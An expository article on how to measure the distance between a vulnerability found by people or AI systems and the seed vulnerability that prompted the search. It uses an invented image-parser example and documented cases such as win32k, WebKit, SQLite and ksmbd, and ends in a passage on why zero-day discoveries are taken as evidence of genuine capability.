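# Measuring how far a discovered bug lies from its seed vulnerability

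## Seeds, found bugs and why the distance between them matters

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do harm, such as reading private data or crashing a service. People who look for vulnerabilities, and the AI systems that now do part of this work, often start from a known one. That vulnerability, or its fix, is the seed of the search, and any vulnerability the search turns up is a found bug. Sometimes the found bug is nearly the same flaw as the seed, and sometimes the two share little more than a broad type of error. Security researchers have no agreed scale for this distance, and the phrase "a new vulnerability" can describe a found bug anywhere in that range.

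### Basic terms

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, an international effort to catalog publicly known vulnerabilities, is the usual reference for counting them. Under the definition in the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a product has a vulnerability if it contains an "instance" of at least one weakness and attackers can exploit it. Each vulnerability receives an identifier, the CVE ID, and a CVE record, a structured entry that names an affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, with a short description and a public reference. Organizations authorized by the program, often the makers of the software, assign the identifiers and write the records.

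The word "instance" in that definition distinguishes a vulnerability, which exists in a particular product, from a weakness, which is a general kind of mistake. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of more than 900 weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes four levels of detail for the entries, from very abstract ones such as "Incorrect Calculation" to mistakes specific to one programming language. A CWE weakness class therefore groups vulnerabilities by the kind of error that caused them. The grouping is loose because, as MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* points out, many vulnerabilities have the same CWE entry as their cause, regardless of vendor or programming language.

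The root cause of a vulnerability is the mistake in code or design whose removal would remove the vulnerability. It can be in a different place from where the damage appears. In one of MITRE's examples, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the variable that stores it. The program therefore reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it. The root cause is the faulty calculation, even though the harm comes from the later write.

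A patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability or only reduces its effects. The glossary for the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) counts both kinds of change as fixes. *Analysis and Remediation*, guidance from CERT/CC, a center that coordinates vulnerability reports, calls the first kind remediation and the second mitigation.

A proof of concept is an input or short program that triggers a vulnerability. Developers can block it without fixing the root cause. Stone (2022), writing for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, described two such cases, one in Windows and one in Chromium, the open-source code beneath the Chrome browser. In both, developers had closed the route that the proof of concept took, and attackers then reached the original flaw by another.

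"Zero-day" has a narrow and a wide sense. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, reserves the term for a vulnerability that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was public. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the wider sense in its glossary entry for *zero day attack*, which requires only that the vulnerability was previously unknown. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch available. Neither term indicates whether a bug is original. A zero-day can be a variant, meaning a found bug that somebody considers related to an earlier one, and Stone judged at least half of the exploited zero-days from early 2022 to be variants of bugs that vendors had already patched.

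Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is the industry's standard way of finding bugs, but it leaves a lot of code untested. Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues report in *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers* that fuzzing covers 29% of Chromium's code. In fuzzing, "seeds" are the sample inputs the fuzzer starts from, and are unrelated to seed vulnerabilities.

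### An invented seed

Suppose a program displays images from files that are divided into blocks. Each block begins with a number that gives its length. The function `read_block` copies a block's contents into a 256-byte area of memory, but the programmer forgot to check whether the stated length exceeds 256. If it does, the function copies past the end of the area and overwrites the adjacent memory.

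A researcher reports the flaw with a proof of concept, an image file that crashes the program. The maintainers quickly add a length check to `open_image`, which calls `read_block` when a user opens a file. They publish the patch, and the flaw receives a CVE record. Anyone can now read what went wrong and where, and the known vulnerability can serve as a seed.

### How variant analysis works

Variant analysis is the established way of searching from a seed. The *CodeQL documentation*, the manual for GitHub's code-searching tool, describes it as using "a known security vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems". *Variant Analysis*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents from the security company Trail of Bits, gives a more detailed procedure. Its steps can be applied to the image program with little difficulty.

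The searcher begins by identifying the cause of the bug, such as "the function copies as many bytes as the file declares, with no upper limit", rather than a symptom, such as "the program crashes on a large block". The wording of the cause determines what will count as similar. Only one function fits the description "`read_block` has no length check", but a great many programs fit "code relies on a length that an outsider supplied".

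The searcher next writes a search pattern that matches only the known bug, to check that they have understood it. If the pattern fails to match that bug, they have misunderstood it and would build every later search on the error.

The searcher then loosens the pattern one element at a time, for example by allowing another function name or a memory area of another size. After each change, the searcher reads all the matches. Trail of Bits recommends stopping when more than half of them are noise. Loosening several elements at once is a common mistake, because the searcher can't tell which change added the noise.

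Assessing the remaining candidates takes most of the judgment. Code that looks like the seed may be harmless because another routine checks the length first. The searcher has to establish which candidates an attacker could reach and how serious each one is.

Microsoft (2018) described much the same sequence inside its own security response center. Engineers analyzed the root cause, wrote queries for code similar in meaning to the original flaw, and sorted the results before sending them for repair. They also kept the queries and reran them periodically. The company aimed to patch all variants together, since any left unpatched would be open to attack.

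A bug found after six loosening steps isn't necessarily farther from the seed than one found after a single step, because the count depends on which element the searcher happened to loosen first. Searches also tend to stay close to the seed. Zheng and colleagues followed what happened after a Chromium bug report in August 2024. Over the next month people searched hard for relatives of the bug, and every one they found lay in code with a structure much like the original's. Four months later the team's own search tool found another relative, which arose through a different chain of function calls. A failure to find distant variants may therefore reflect how people searched, and is poor evidence that none exist.

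Some practitioners do not limit variant analysis to looking for the same mistake. Stone also includes a closer audit of the whole component that contained the bug, and changes to fuzzers that should have caught it. Such an audit can easily find a flaw with a quite different cause.

### Four found bugs from one seed

Say that four searchers now start from the patched image program, and each reports a vulnerability.

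One of them notices that the program also draws small previews of the images in a folder. The preview routine calls `read_block` directly, bypassing the check the maintainers put in `open_image`, so an attacker can still reach the old flaw. We call this the other-path bug.

Another searcher finds the copied-function bug. Years ago, a developer copied `read_block` under a new name into a second source file, which handles animated images. The copy is missing the same check, and no change to the original function would repair it.

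A third reads the patch and finds the unrelated-program bug in an audio player that other people wrote, which shares no code with the image program. The player receives sound in packets, and each packet includes its own length. Here too the programmer forgot to compare that length with the space available.

The last searcher keeps reading `read_block` and finds a different bug a few lines below the copying step. When the function meets a damaged block, it frees a piece of memory and then continues to use it. This mistake concerns the lifetime of memory and has nothing to do with lengths. We call it the next-door bug.

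All four searchers would announce "a new vulnerability", and CVE identifiers would do little to tell the announcements apart. Under the CVE Program's rules, the main test for separate identifiers is whether developers can fix one vulnerability without fixing the other. The next-door bug and the unrelated-program bug both pass. So does the copied-function bug, since someone can repair the copy and leave the original alone. Yet if the developer had carried the same lines into a separate product, both products would share one identifier, because they would be vulnerable through shared code. The other-path bug could go either way, because the numbering authority may issue a new identifier or keep the old one when an incomplete fix leaves a hole. The authority also uses its judgment in hard cases. The rules help people refer to the same flaw by the same name reasonably well, as intended, but a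 count of identifiers is a bad guide to how much is new.

### Who needs the distance

Maintainers need to know this distance to judge their own work. A report of the other-path bug means that the patch was incomplete. A report of the copied-function bug means that the patch may have fixed the original function properly, but that nobody looked for copies. CERT/CC advises developers to check for both problems, and has come across vulnerabilities in several projects that arose because a single developer had copied the same flawed code into each. This checking matters because, as Stone explains, attackers have to start from scratch after a thorough fix but can reuse most of what they know after a partial one. Neither the unrelated-program bug nor the next-door bug reflects on the quality of the patch, although the next-door bug might persuade the maintainers to reread the rest of the file.

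People who evaluate AI systems want to know what a discovery implies about the system's ability. A plain text search might find the copied function. To find the bug in the unrelated program, a system has to recognize a mistake in code that looks nothing like the seed, and to find the next-door bug, it has to notice something the seed did not describe. But a more distant bug is not necessarily harder to find. A fuzzer might hit the next-door bug within minutes, while the other path to `read_block` might run through a part of the program that hardly anyone understands.

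Readers of discovery claims, such as customers, journalists and officials, mostly see a headline and a CVE number. Charrier and colleagues write that AI agents can discover "previously unknown security flaws". A company could describe all four of the found bugs that way with very little exaggeration. The ambiguity arises in real cases as well as invented ones. For example, Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the SQLite database engine after starting from recent changes to SQLite's code.

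These groups may well need different measures. A maintainer mainly wants to know whether one correct fix would remove both bugs. An evaluator wants to know how much the seed revealed about the discovered bug, and a reader wants to know how much of the discovery was already public.

### Three kinds of distance

Code distance is how far apart two bugs are in location and how much their code differs in text or structure. Root-cause distance is how different the underlying mistakes are. Exploitation distance is how much the bugs differ in how an attacker reaches them and what the attacker gains.

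Vulnerability descriptions often mix root cause with exploitation. MITRE warns that "execute malicious code" describes the result of an attack, and that "unauthenticated remote attacker" describes a precondition. Only wording like "improper bounds check" names the weakness itself. Two records can therefore sound alike because the attacks have the same result, even though the programmers made different mistakes.

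Compared with the original flaw in `read_block`, the four found bugs look like this:

| Found bug | Code | Root cause | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-path | Same function | Same missing check | Folder preview instead of opening a file; same overwriting of memory |
| Copied-function | Second source file, nearly identical text | Same missing check, repeated in the copy | Animated image instead of a still one; same overwriting of memory |
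| Unrelated-program | Different program, no shared code | Same kind of missing check | Incoming sound packet; overwriting of memory in an audio player |
| Next-door | Same function, a few lines down | Use of memory after its release | Image file opened in the ordinary way; access to released memory |

The next-door bug is about as close to the seed as possible in code, but the furthest from it in root cause. The reverse is true of the unrelated-program bug. Ranking the two by overall distance therefore requires deciding whether code or root cause counts for more.

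## What "variant" covers and when a found bug is still the same bug

Any scale of distance needs a zero point, where the found bug is the seed itself, either reached by another route or reintroduced when someone undid the fix. The usual word for a related bug, "variant", doesn't distinguish this case, because security researchers use it both for flaws identical to an earlier one and for flaws that only resemble one.

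### Definitions of "variant"

Trail of Bits defines variants fairly strictly, as other instances of a bug that share its root cause and codebase. The other-path bug and the copied-function bug would qualify as variants of the flaw in `read_block`. The unrelated-program bug would not, because it is in a different codebase, nor would the next-door bug, because it has a different cause.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that studied Chromium, instead use the term "recurring vulnerabilities" in *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities*. They mean flaws with similar characteristics that reappear across different projects, mainly because developers reuse code. This boundary is almost the reverse of Trail of Bits's. A second copy inside the same program doesn't count because it doesn't cross from one project to another, while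 the flaw in the audio player might count if the two programs share enough of their logic. The group's test set is narrower than its definition. It consists of 78 cases in which developers had carried a patch from one project to another, so every flaw in it was close enough to the original for an adapted version of the same fix to work.

Project Zero uses the term more loosely. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, lists six exploited zero-days as variants and describes them as "closely related" to vulnerabilities that were already public. The six vary widely in how close they are. According to Stone, two flaws in splwow64, a Windows printing component, differ only in the type of message that triggers them. At the other extreme, a flaw in Apple's font-handling code resembles one that a researcher had reported to Microsoft six years earlier. Both companies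 had started from the same Adobe code but had developed it separately for more than 20 years. The two flaws are in different operations, but in both the code mishandles a negative count. Stone admits that nobody would necessarily have expected Apple to pick up Microsoft's patch. Stone also lists two earlier bugs beside a flaw in Chrome for Android, but concedes that one of them may be unrelated, and only an early sign that the component needed a closer look.

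MITRE uses "variant" in an unrelated sense. In its CWE list, a "Variant" is an entry at the most specific of four levels of detail, reserved for weaknesses that belong to one type of product, typically one language or technology. For example, "Struts: Incomplete validate() Method Definition" can occur only in programs that use Struts, a toolkit for web applications. A Variant entry usually specifies at least three of five dimensions (behavior, property, technology, language and resource), whereas a "Base" entry, one level up, specifies two or three. The label describes how specific the classification is, so two bugs can share a Variant entry even if nobody derived one from the other, and a bug that Project Zero calls a variant may have only a Base or Class entry.

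### Project Zero's counts

The term "variant" is loose, but Project Zero has counted variants among the zero-days that attackers exploited. It counted 6 of 24 (25%) for 2020, and Stone found at least 9 of 18 for the first half of 2022. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 of 41 (41%) for all of 2022. Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021.

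Google lists less thorough patching by vendors and greater use of variants by attackers as possible explanations for the rise since 2020. Defenders may also have become better at catching zero-days that are variants, or at recognizing them as variants once caught. Better recognition would raise the count even if the bugs were no more closely related than before.

The totals also vary between reviews. Google's review of 2022 gives a total of 69 exploited zero-days for 2021. Stone and Sadowski (2024) count 106 for the same year and 97 for 2023 in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, the first annual review that Google's threat analysts prepared with the security firm Mandiant. A share of variants based on the newer totals would not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages.

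### One label for several relations

What the count includes matters more here than its size. Stone's half-year review explains how some of the 2022 bugs were related to their predecessors, and the explanations differ considerably:

| Where the found bug was | What developers had done about the earlier bug | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser | Fixed it fully in 2013, then undid the fix in 2016 | The old bug, back again |
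| win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows | Blocked the path that the proof of concept took | The same cause, reached by another path |
| IOMobileFrameBuffer, an iOS component | Set a maximum for a size but no minimum | The same kind of overflow, through the missing bound |
| Google's Pixel phones | Fixed it in another subsystem of Linux | The same mistake in a second place |

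The WebKit case is unusual because the original developers had done almost everything right. Stone (2022) reports that in 2013 they fixed every path to the flaw, including the one attackers later used, and added a test. In 2016 another developer reorganized the code in two changes, the first touching 40 files and the second 95, and the second change removed the protection from one function. The bug then stayed open for five years. PetitPotam, a Windows flaw, also came back after a patch regressed.

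The Pixel flaw was still listed as a variant after the bug it was paired with changed. In June 2022, Stone described it as the same bug in a different subsystem, but Google's table for the full year pairs it with a different vulnerability, CVE-2021-28664, which attackers had exploited in 2021. For 13 of the 17 entries, the full-year table gives only the identifier of the earlier vulnerability, at most with a nickname or a note that attackers had exploited it, and doesn't explain how the two bugs are related. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the attackers found a new mistake or only a new way to reach an old one.

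### The fix test

The fix test distinguishes those two possibilities. The tester takes a version of the program that contains both bugs, applies a correct fix for the seed, and checks whether the found bug is still there. If it is, the bugs are separate; otherwise they were the same bug, and the distance is zero.

Among the four invented bugs, only the other-path bug disappears when the maintainers move the length check into `read_block`. The test gives the same result for the other three, although one is a near-identical copy and another is in a program that shares no code with the seed. The test can therefore identify a bug at distance zero from the seed, but it can't measure how far away the others are.

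A seed's proof of concept can fail to trigger a bug that has the same cause, so a failed rerun does not show that the bug is new. When Stone ran the 2013 test case on the WebKit version that attackers exploited in 2022, it did not cause a crash. The test case reached the flaw through a different function and relied on behavior that developers had since blocked. Yet both bugs arose because WebKit did not track whether an object was still needed before freeing it, and the 2022 patch restored the protection that the 2013 patch had added.

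The win32k pair is a good case for applying the test because Microsoft wrote two different fixes. Windows can give each window some extra memory. The kernel stores a value that locates this memory and a flag that determines how to interpret the value. In *CVE-2021-1732*, Jin traces the seed to a callback in which the kernel hands control to an ordinary program to set aside this memory. The program can change the flag during the callback. The kernel then continues with a value and a flag that no longer match, and accesses the wrong memory.

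Microsoft's patch for the seed added a check that the flag had not changed. According to *Inside Win32k Exploitation* by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft put the check in the function that creates windows, where the known attack had triggered the flaw. But other functions led to the same callback, and in the found bug, CVE-2022-21882, attackers used one that had no such check. Unit 42 thinks the bug's discoverer probably just read the patch and looked for other callers. Microsoft then wrote a broader fix. RyeLv explains in *CVE-2022-21882* that the new check is inside the callback function itself, so every caller has to pass it.

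The fix test can now give two answers:

- With the narrow fix from 2021, the found bug survives, so there are two bugs.
- With the broad fix from 2022, both disappear, so there is one.

The definition of the test calls for a correct fix, but whether a fix is correct depends on how much "the vulnerability" includes. Stone calls a patch correct if it prevents all exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive if it also reaches every place that needs it, including all the variants. Jin's title locates the flaw in the window-creation function. On that description, the 2021 patch was correct but not comprehensive. If the flaw is instead that any callback of this kind can leave the flag and the value inconsistent, the patch was not even correct. The official bug classes do not resolve this. Jin files the seed under "flag setting out of sync" and RyeLv files the found bug under "object type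 confusion", yet RyeLv distinguishes the two only by which function made the call.

Requiring a comprehensive fix would make the test useless, because such a fix removes every variant by definition. A broad enough fix can also remove unrelated bugs. Deleting `read_block` from the image program, for example, would remove the next-door bug too, but that wouldn't show that it was the same flaw. The tester therefore has to write down the root cause first and then apply a fix that corrects only that cause, and the result means very little without a description of the fix.

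Two bugs that look different can count as one if a single small fix would have prevented both. FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, had a flaw in 2014 and another in 2020 in the same function, which loads images stored inside fonts. Each time, the program reserved too little memory for an image. In 2014 a multiplication produced a number too large for its variable. In 2020 the program truncated the width and height to smaller numbers before multiplying them. The 2014 patch checked the dimensions only after the program had copied them, and the 2020 patch moved the check earlier, to the original numbers in the file. Stone argues that an early check in 2014 would have prevented both flaws. If so, they are one bug by the fix test, and its root cause is a missing check on the image's dimensions, though someone who located the root cause in the arithmetic would count two bugs.

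### How the CVE Program counts

The CVE Program's main criterion is whether bugs are independently fixable, which differs from the fix test despite sounding similar. The criterion dates back at least to a draft from the CVE Program (2016), which proposed it to replace counting by type of vulnerability.

By this criterion, two bugs are separate if a fix can be narrow enough to remove one without the other. Under the fix test with a broad fix, they are one bug if a single correction removes both. The win32k pair meets both conditions, because a check in the window-creation function repairs only the seed, while a check in the callback repairs both bugs. It is therefore consistent to give the pair two identifiers and still say that attackers came back to the same bug.

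The current CVE Program rules also include defaults for doubtful cases. A numbering authority should assign one identifier if it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, but different identifiers if it is unsure whether two products share the vulnerable code. It should treat two errors as one vulnerability when one occurs only as a result of the other, such as a buffer overflow that requires an integer overflow.

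Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, a commentary from a company that makes code-scanning tools, objects that "independently fixable" is too vague for practical use. In its example, one change to a flawed protocol might in theory repair every product that uses it, but in practice each maker may have to write its own fix. This is much the same as the objection to the fix test. People can disagree about which fixes are realistic, and the number of vulnerabilities counted depends on which fixes they accept.

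After an incomplete fix, a single new identifier can cover bugs at different distances from the original. JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer, had a flaw identified as CVE-2019-1367. As Stone recounts, Microsoft patched it, but the original proof of concept still worked. Microsoft's next patch, under the new identifier CVE-2019-1429, fixed both the rest of the old flaw, which was at zero distance, and a variant slightly farther away. The 2013 WebKit bug never received an identifier, so a search of CVE records would not have found the closest possible match for the 2022 bug. The current rules recommend that authorities explain how identifiers and fixes relate to each other where this would be useful, and a sentence doing so in the record would be more informative than the identifier itself.

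### Crashes that survive a patch

Automated tools can now produce ambiguous cases in bulk. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, a system in which a language model writes proofs of concept for known bugs. The researchers tested it on 203 vulnerabilities from ten open-source projects, about half of them in binutils, a set of tools for handling program files. For each vulnerability, they gave PAGENT the source code from just before the fix and the location of the flaw, but withheld the fix and the original crashing input. PAGENT could run its attempts on a version of the program with built-in error detection, and it received a report of which parts of the code each attempt reached.

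The best version of PAGENT produced a working input for 130 of the 203 bugs. The researchers then ran PAGENT's inputs on the patched programs, which should no longer have contained the known bug, and reported that the patched program also crashed in 32 cases.

Desai and colleagues suggest that such a crash occurs either because the patch was incomplete and the old vulnerability survived, or because PAGENT happened to find a different vulnerability that the patch didn't cover. They don't say which explanation fits each of the 32 cases. Their reading of the system's logs lends some support to the second. The reports led PAGENT to try to reach as much code as possible on the way to its target, which took it into areas that may have had nothing to do with the known bug. But the logs show how PAGENT arrived at an input, not which mistake caused a particular crash. The paper describes the 32 cases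 as vulnerabilities, although several inputs could in principle crash a program through the same remaining flaw.

Running an input on the patched program applies the fix test with the developers' own fix. If that fix was narrow, an input that still crashes the program may be reaching the old bug by another path, as in win32k. To tell the old bug from a new one, someone would have to trace each crash to its cause, write a fix that corrects the seed's root cause wherever the program relies on it, and run the input again. If the program no longer crashes, the developers' patch was incomplete, but if it still does and the new fix is sound, PAGENT found a different bug.

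## Two starting points: the designated seed and the nearest known bug

The fix test compares a found bug with one earlier bug, which can be either the designated seed or the nearest known bug. The designated seed is the vulnerability that the searcher received or picked at the start. The nearest known bug is the known vulnerability that most resembles the found bug, even if the searcher never saw it. The choice can reverse the result, because a bug that is far from its designated seed may be nearly a copy of one that has been public for years.

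### Definitions

Write *d*(*s*, *f*) for the distance from the designated seed *s* to the found bug *f*. Here *d* can stand for code distance, root-cause distance or exploitation distance, provided it keeps the same meaning throughout. Next, gather the earlier bugs that count as known into a known set, *K*. The distance from *f* to its nearest known bug is the smallest value of *d*(*k*, *f*) for any bug *k* in *K*:

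*D*(*K*, *f*) = minimum of *d*(*k*, *f*) over every *k* in *K*

A person can find the nearest known bug without numerical distances by judging which of any two bugs is closer to *f*, so grades such as "near" and "far" are enough. The set of known bugs must exclude *f* itself and anything that became known only after *f* was discovered. Otherwise, every bug would eventually be at distance zero from something in the set.

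In the invented example, the unrelated-program bug in the audio player is far in code from its seed, the flaw in `read_block`. But suppose the player's developers had fixed the same mistake two years ago in the routine that reads song titles. That old flaw is much closer to the found bug, though the searcher may never have heard of it. Then *d*(*s*, *f*) is large while *D*(*K*, *f*) is small.

When *K* includes the seed, *D*(*K*, *f*) cannot exceed *d*(*s*, *f*), because *D* is the smallest distance from *f* to any bug in *K*. A found bug that is close to its seed is therefore also close to a known bug. This may not be true if *K* omits the seed, for example when a team starts from an unpublished bug and compares the result only with public ones.

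The distance to the nearest known bug also depends on the date. Adding bugs to *K* can lower *D*(*K*, *f*) but can't raise it. In *SoK*, a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026. The same discovery could therefore look less original in December than in January.

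The distance to the nearest known bug also depends on how hard people search. Nobody can closely read hundreds of thousands of records, so in practice people compare *f* with a small part of *K*, and the smallest distance they find is only an upper bound on the true one. Anyone can lower the bound by naming a closer bug. A claim that nothing similar was known therefore partly reflects how hard somebody looked. The distance to the designated seed doesn't depend on search effort or on which other bugs people publish, because it involves only two bugs.

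### Big Sleep's SQLite flaw

The SQLite flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found in 2024 has a well-documented seed but no documented nearest known bug. According to Google Project Zero, the team collected recent commits (recorded changes to source code) and discarded the trivial ones. They then gave the agent a commit's message and changed lines, and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that might still need fixing. They expected this starting point to suit language models better than an open-ended search because it removes much of the ambiguity.

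In the successful run, which used the Gemini 1.5 Pro model, the seed was a large commit that changed how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, which are data sources that code presents as if they were ordinary tables. The agent predicted that any mistake would be in one of two functions connected with the change. It tried to run a modified version of the commit's own test, but the test needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked. The agent switched to a built-in virtual table called `generate_series`, and queries on that table reached another function, `seriesBestIndex`, which contained the flaw.

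SQLite identifies a table's columns by number and uses −1 as a sentinel for the row identifier. Any code that reads the column number must handle −1 separately. `seriesBestIndex` treated it as an ordinary column number, calculated a negative index into a small array, and wrote to memory before the start of the array.

The team described the bug as "only loosely related to the changes in the seed commit". The two are fairly close in the code, because one of the functions the agent was investigating calls `seriesBestIndex`. Their root causes are harder to compare, because the team presented the seed as a code change and did not identify a vulnerability that it fixed. The agent guessed that the older code had matched parts of a query to the wrong index numbers, a problem that concerned wrong results or slow queries more than security. There may be no original flaw to measure from. The missing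 extension also seems to have influenced the result nearly as much as the commit did, because it led the agent to `generate_series`.

The team doesn't name a nearest known bug. The obvious place to look is SQLite's history of fixes to other code that mishandled the −1 marker. Any such fix would be closer to the found bug in root cause than the seed was. The team did try to find the flaw by fuzzing, but failed after 150 hours of processor time. This is evidence that the bug was hard for a fuzzer to reach, but not that SQLite's records contained no similar bug.

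### A bug found without a seed

The SQLite case had a seed but no known close relative. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described the opposite situation in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan had found a vulnerability by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and wanted to test whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too.

This known vulnerability, which we call the login bug, was in code that checks a user's identity through Kerberos, a common authentication system. Under some conditions the server freed the memory for `sess->user`, the object that held the user's details, without replacing it. Later code could still try to use the freed object, a mistake called a use-after-free.

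Heelan's prompt contained an overview of ksmbd, an instruction to look for use-after-free bugs, a strong warning against false alarms, and the code itself, but no description of the login bug. Heelan ran it 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code, including everything relevant to the login bug. The model found the bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counts 28 false reports, although these figures add up to 102. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, found the bug in 3 of 100 runs.

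Heelan then enlarged the input to about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands that the server accepts, and ran the experiment another 100 times. o3 found the login bug only once, but among the other outputs Heelan noticed a report of a similar, previously unknown bug. When a user logs off, the server frees `sess->user`, even though the protocol allows a second connection to share the session and the server may still be using the object for that connection. The entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), gives the same cause. Heelan doesn't state how many runs reported the logoff bug, so its discovery rate is unknown.

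The prompt named no vulnerability, so there was no designated seed and *d*(*s*, *f*) is undefined. The instruction to look for use-after-free bugs was a substantial hint, but it specified a class of mistake rather than a particular bug. The distance to the nearest known bug was still small, because the login bug was in the same server and involved the same type of mistake with the same object.

Some of that closeness follows from the experiment's design. Heelan had asked for one class of bug in one component, so any real discovery was bound to resemble the login bug to some extent. A reader who commented on the post also found a semantic connection between the two bugs unsurprising. The closeness doesn't show that o3 worked from the login bug, and the run that reported the logoff bug had failed to report the login bug.

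A strict benchmark would have scored that run as a failure. *HoF-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether models can rediscover 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had already found. It gives credit only for the identical vulnerability, not for another flaw in the same file or of the same class. This rule is sensible for measuring rediscovery, but it discards the kind of result that made Heelan's experiment famous.

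### Applying the fix test to the logoff bug

Heelan's original fix for the login bug added one line that cleared the server's `sess->user` reference after freeing the object. Later code would then treat the session as having no user instead of following the reference to freed memory. This fix leaves the logoff bug in place, so by this version of the test the two are separate bugs.

Heelan realized from o3's report that the login fix was incomplete, because the logoff code already cleared the reference in the same way and was still vulnerable. If two connections share a session, one can use the object in the brief interval between the other freeing it and clearing the reference. The remaining problem in the login code has its own identifier, and NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail* confirms that clearing the reference left this gap.

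The login code thus contained two mistakes. It left behind a reference to freed memory, and it freed the object without checking whether another connection was using it. The logoff bug shares only the second mistake. If the developers changed the server to keep the object in memory until every connection had finished with it, that fix would remove both the logoff bug and the leftover login bug, so they would count as one bug under the fix test. The fix might not remove the original login bug, because the server could still use the old reference after the last connection had finished.

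On this reading, the logoff bug is closest to the leftover bug, CVE-2025-37924, and slightly farther from the bug that Heelan used as a benchmark. But Heelan noticed the leftover bug only because of o3's report of the logoff bug. The leftover bug therefore does not belong in the known set for this discovery, even though its flawed code already existed.

Heelan went back to o3's earlier outputs about the login bug and saw that some of them had already explained why clearing the reference was insufficient. They were in a collection of mostly wrong reports that nobody had read carefully enough. Most people would probably say that the leftover bug was still unknown, but anyone who defines *K* has to decide whether such a report makes a bug known.

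### Which bugs count as known

The narrowest known set consists of the bugs described in the prompt. This set is easy to publish and check, and if the prompt describes exactly one bug, *D*(*K*, *f*) equals *d*(*s*, *f*). But it is also easy to keep the set empty by describing no bugs in the prompt. Judged only against the prompt, o3's logoff bug would have no known relative.

A project's own history is a wider set that includes past fixes, bug reports and tests. It covers flaws that never received an identifier, such as the WebKit bug that developers fixed in 2013 and later reintroduced. It can also contain bugs at distance zero from a new discovery, because some fixes don't work. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. A searcher can find such a bug by checking whether an old fix worked. The main weakness of this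 set is that it leaves out related bugs in other projects.

Public CVE records cover many projects, but the collection is so large that nearly every bug has a loose match in it. More than 300,000 records across MITRE's list of about 900 weaknesses average roughly 300 per weakness, although the real distribution is surely very uneven. If *d* compares only weakness classes, most found bugs will be at distance zero from hundreds of known ones, and the measurement will be almost uninformative. A wide known set is useful only with a fairly fine measure of distance. Comparing code usually also requires following a record's references to find the code.

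Public records also omit vulnerabilities that people keep private. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. A discovered bug that isn't close to any publicly known bug may still be identical to one that a government or a criminal group has held for some time.

For an AI system, the most relevant set may be its training data, which the model can draw on even when the prompt contains no sign of it. In the SQLite experiment, the Big Sleep team saw the model go straight to `generate_series` in some runs without looking up which virtual tables existed, and concluded that it was using prior knowledge. But developers rarely publish their training data, and a model can't necessarily use every document it was trained on. An outsider can usually establish only that a similar bug was public before the model's training ended.

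The right set depends on the question. Searching the project's history can reveal an incomplete repair, but a claim of originality requires checking the public record and, if an AI system found the bug, its likely training data. Two people can therefore correctly report very different values of *D*(*K*, *f*) for the same bug.

### Several seeds, and seeds that the agent picks

When a searcher starts with several known bugs, the simplest approach is to treat them as a set, *S*, and use the distance from *f* to the closest one, *D*(*S*, *f*). This distance tends to shrink as *S* grows, so a discovery from one seed is not directly comparable with a discovery from a thousand. If the searcher receives every bug in the known set, *K*, then *S* = *K* and the two distances are equal.

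Big Sleep's experiment involved many commits, but the account of the successful run identifies a single commit as its designated seed. The team selected that run after it had succeeded, so it's unclear how much the pairing of seed and bug means. The agent might have reached `seriesBestIndex` just as well from another commit, or without one. Finding out would require repeated runs with the seed, with other seeds and without any.

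The minimum also doesn't account for combinations of seeds. Suppose a searcher receives two seeds, the missing length check in `read_block` and a use-after-free in another program, and then finds the next-door bug, the use-after-free a few lines farther down in `read_block`. One seed supplied the location and the other the type of mistake. The found bug is still far from each seed in one respect, so any formula that compares bugs one pair at a time will overstate how much the searcher had to work out.

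Agents can also choose their own seeds, as Claude did when it found a bug in the document-processing software Ghostscript after reading the project's past fixes. If the agent settles on one fix before it begins searching, that fix is the designated seed. But an agent might open forty old fixes, abandon most of them and find a bug while reading the forty-first. Anyone who names the seed afterwards can make the discovery look more original by choosing a distant one. A more defensible rule would define *S* as all the fixes the agent opened before it first described the bug. Even a complete log of opened fixes would miss a seed that the model took from its training data.

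### The argument from zero-days

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic explain that they tested their model on unknown vulnerabilities to rule out help from training data. A model that finds a known vulnerability may be reproducing a description from its training data. They reason that the training data cannot describe a bug nobody knew about, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

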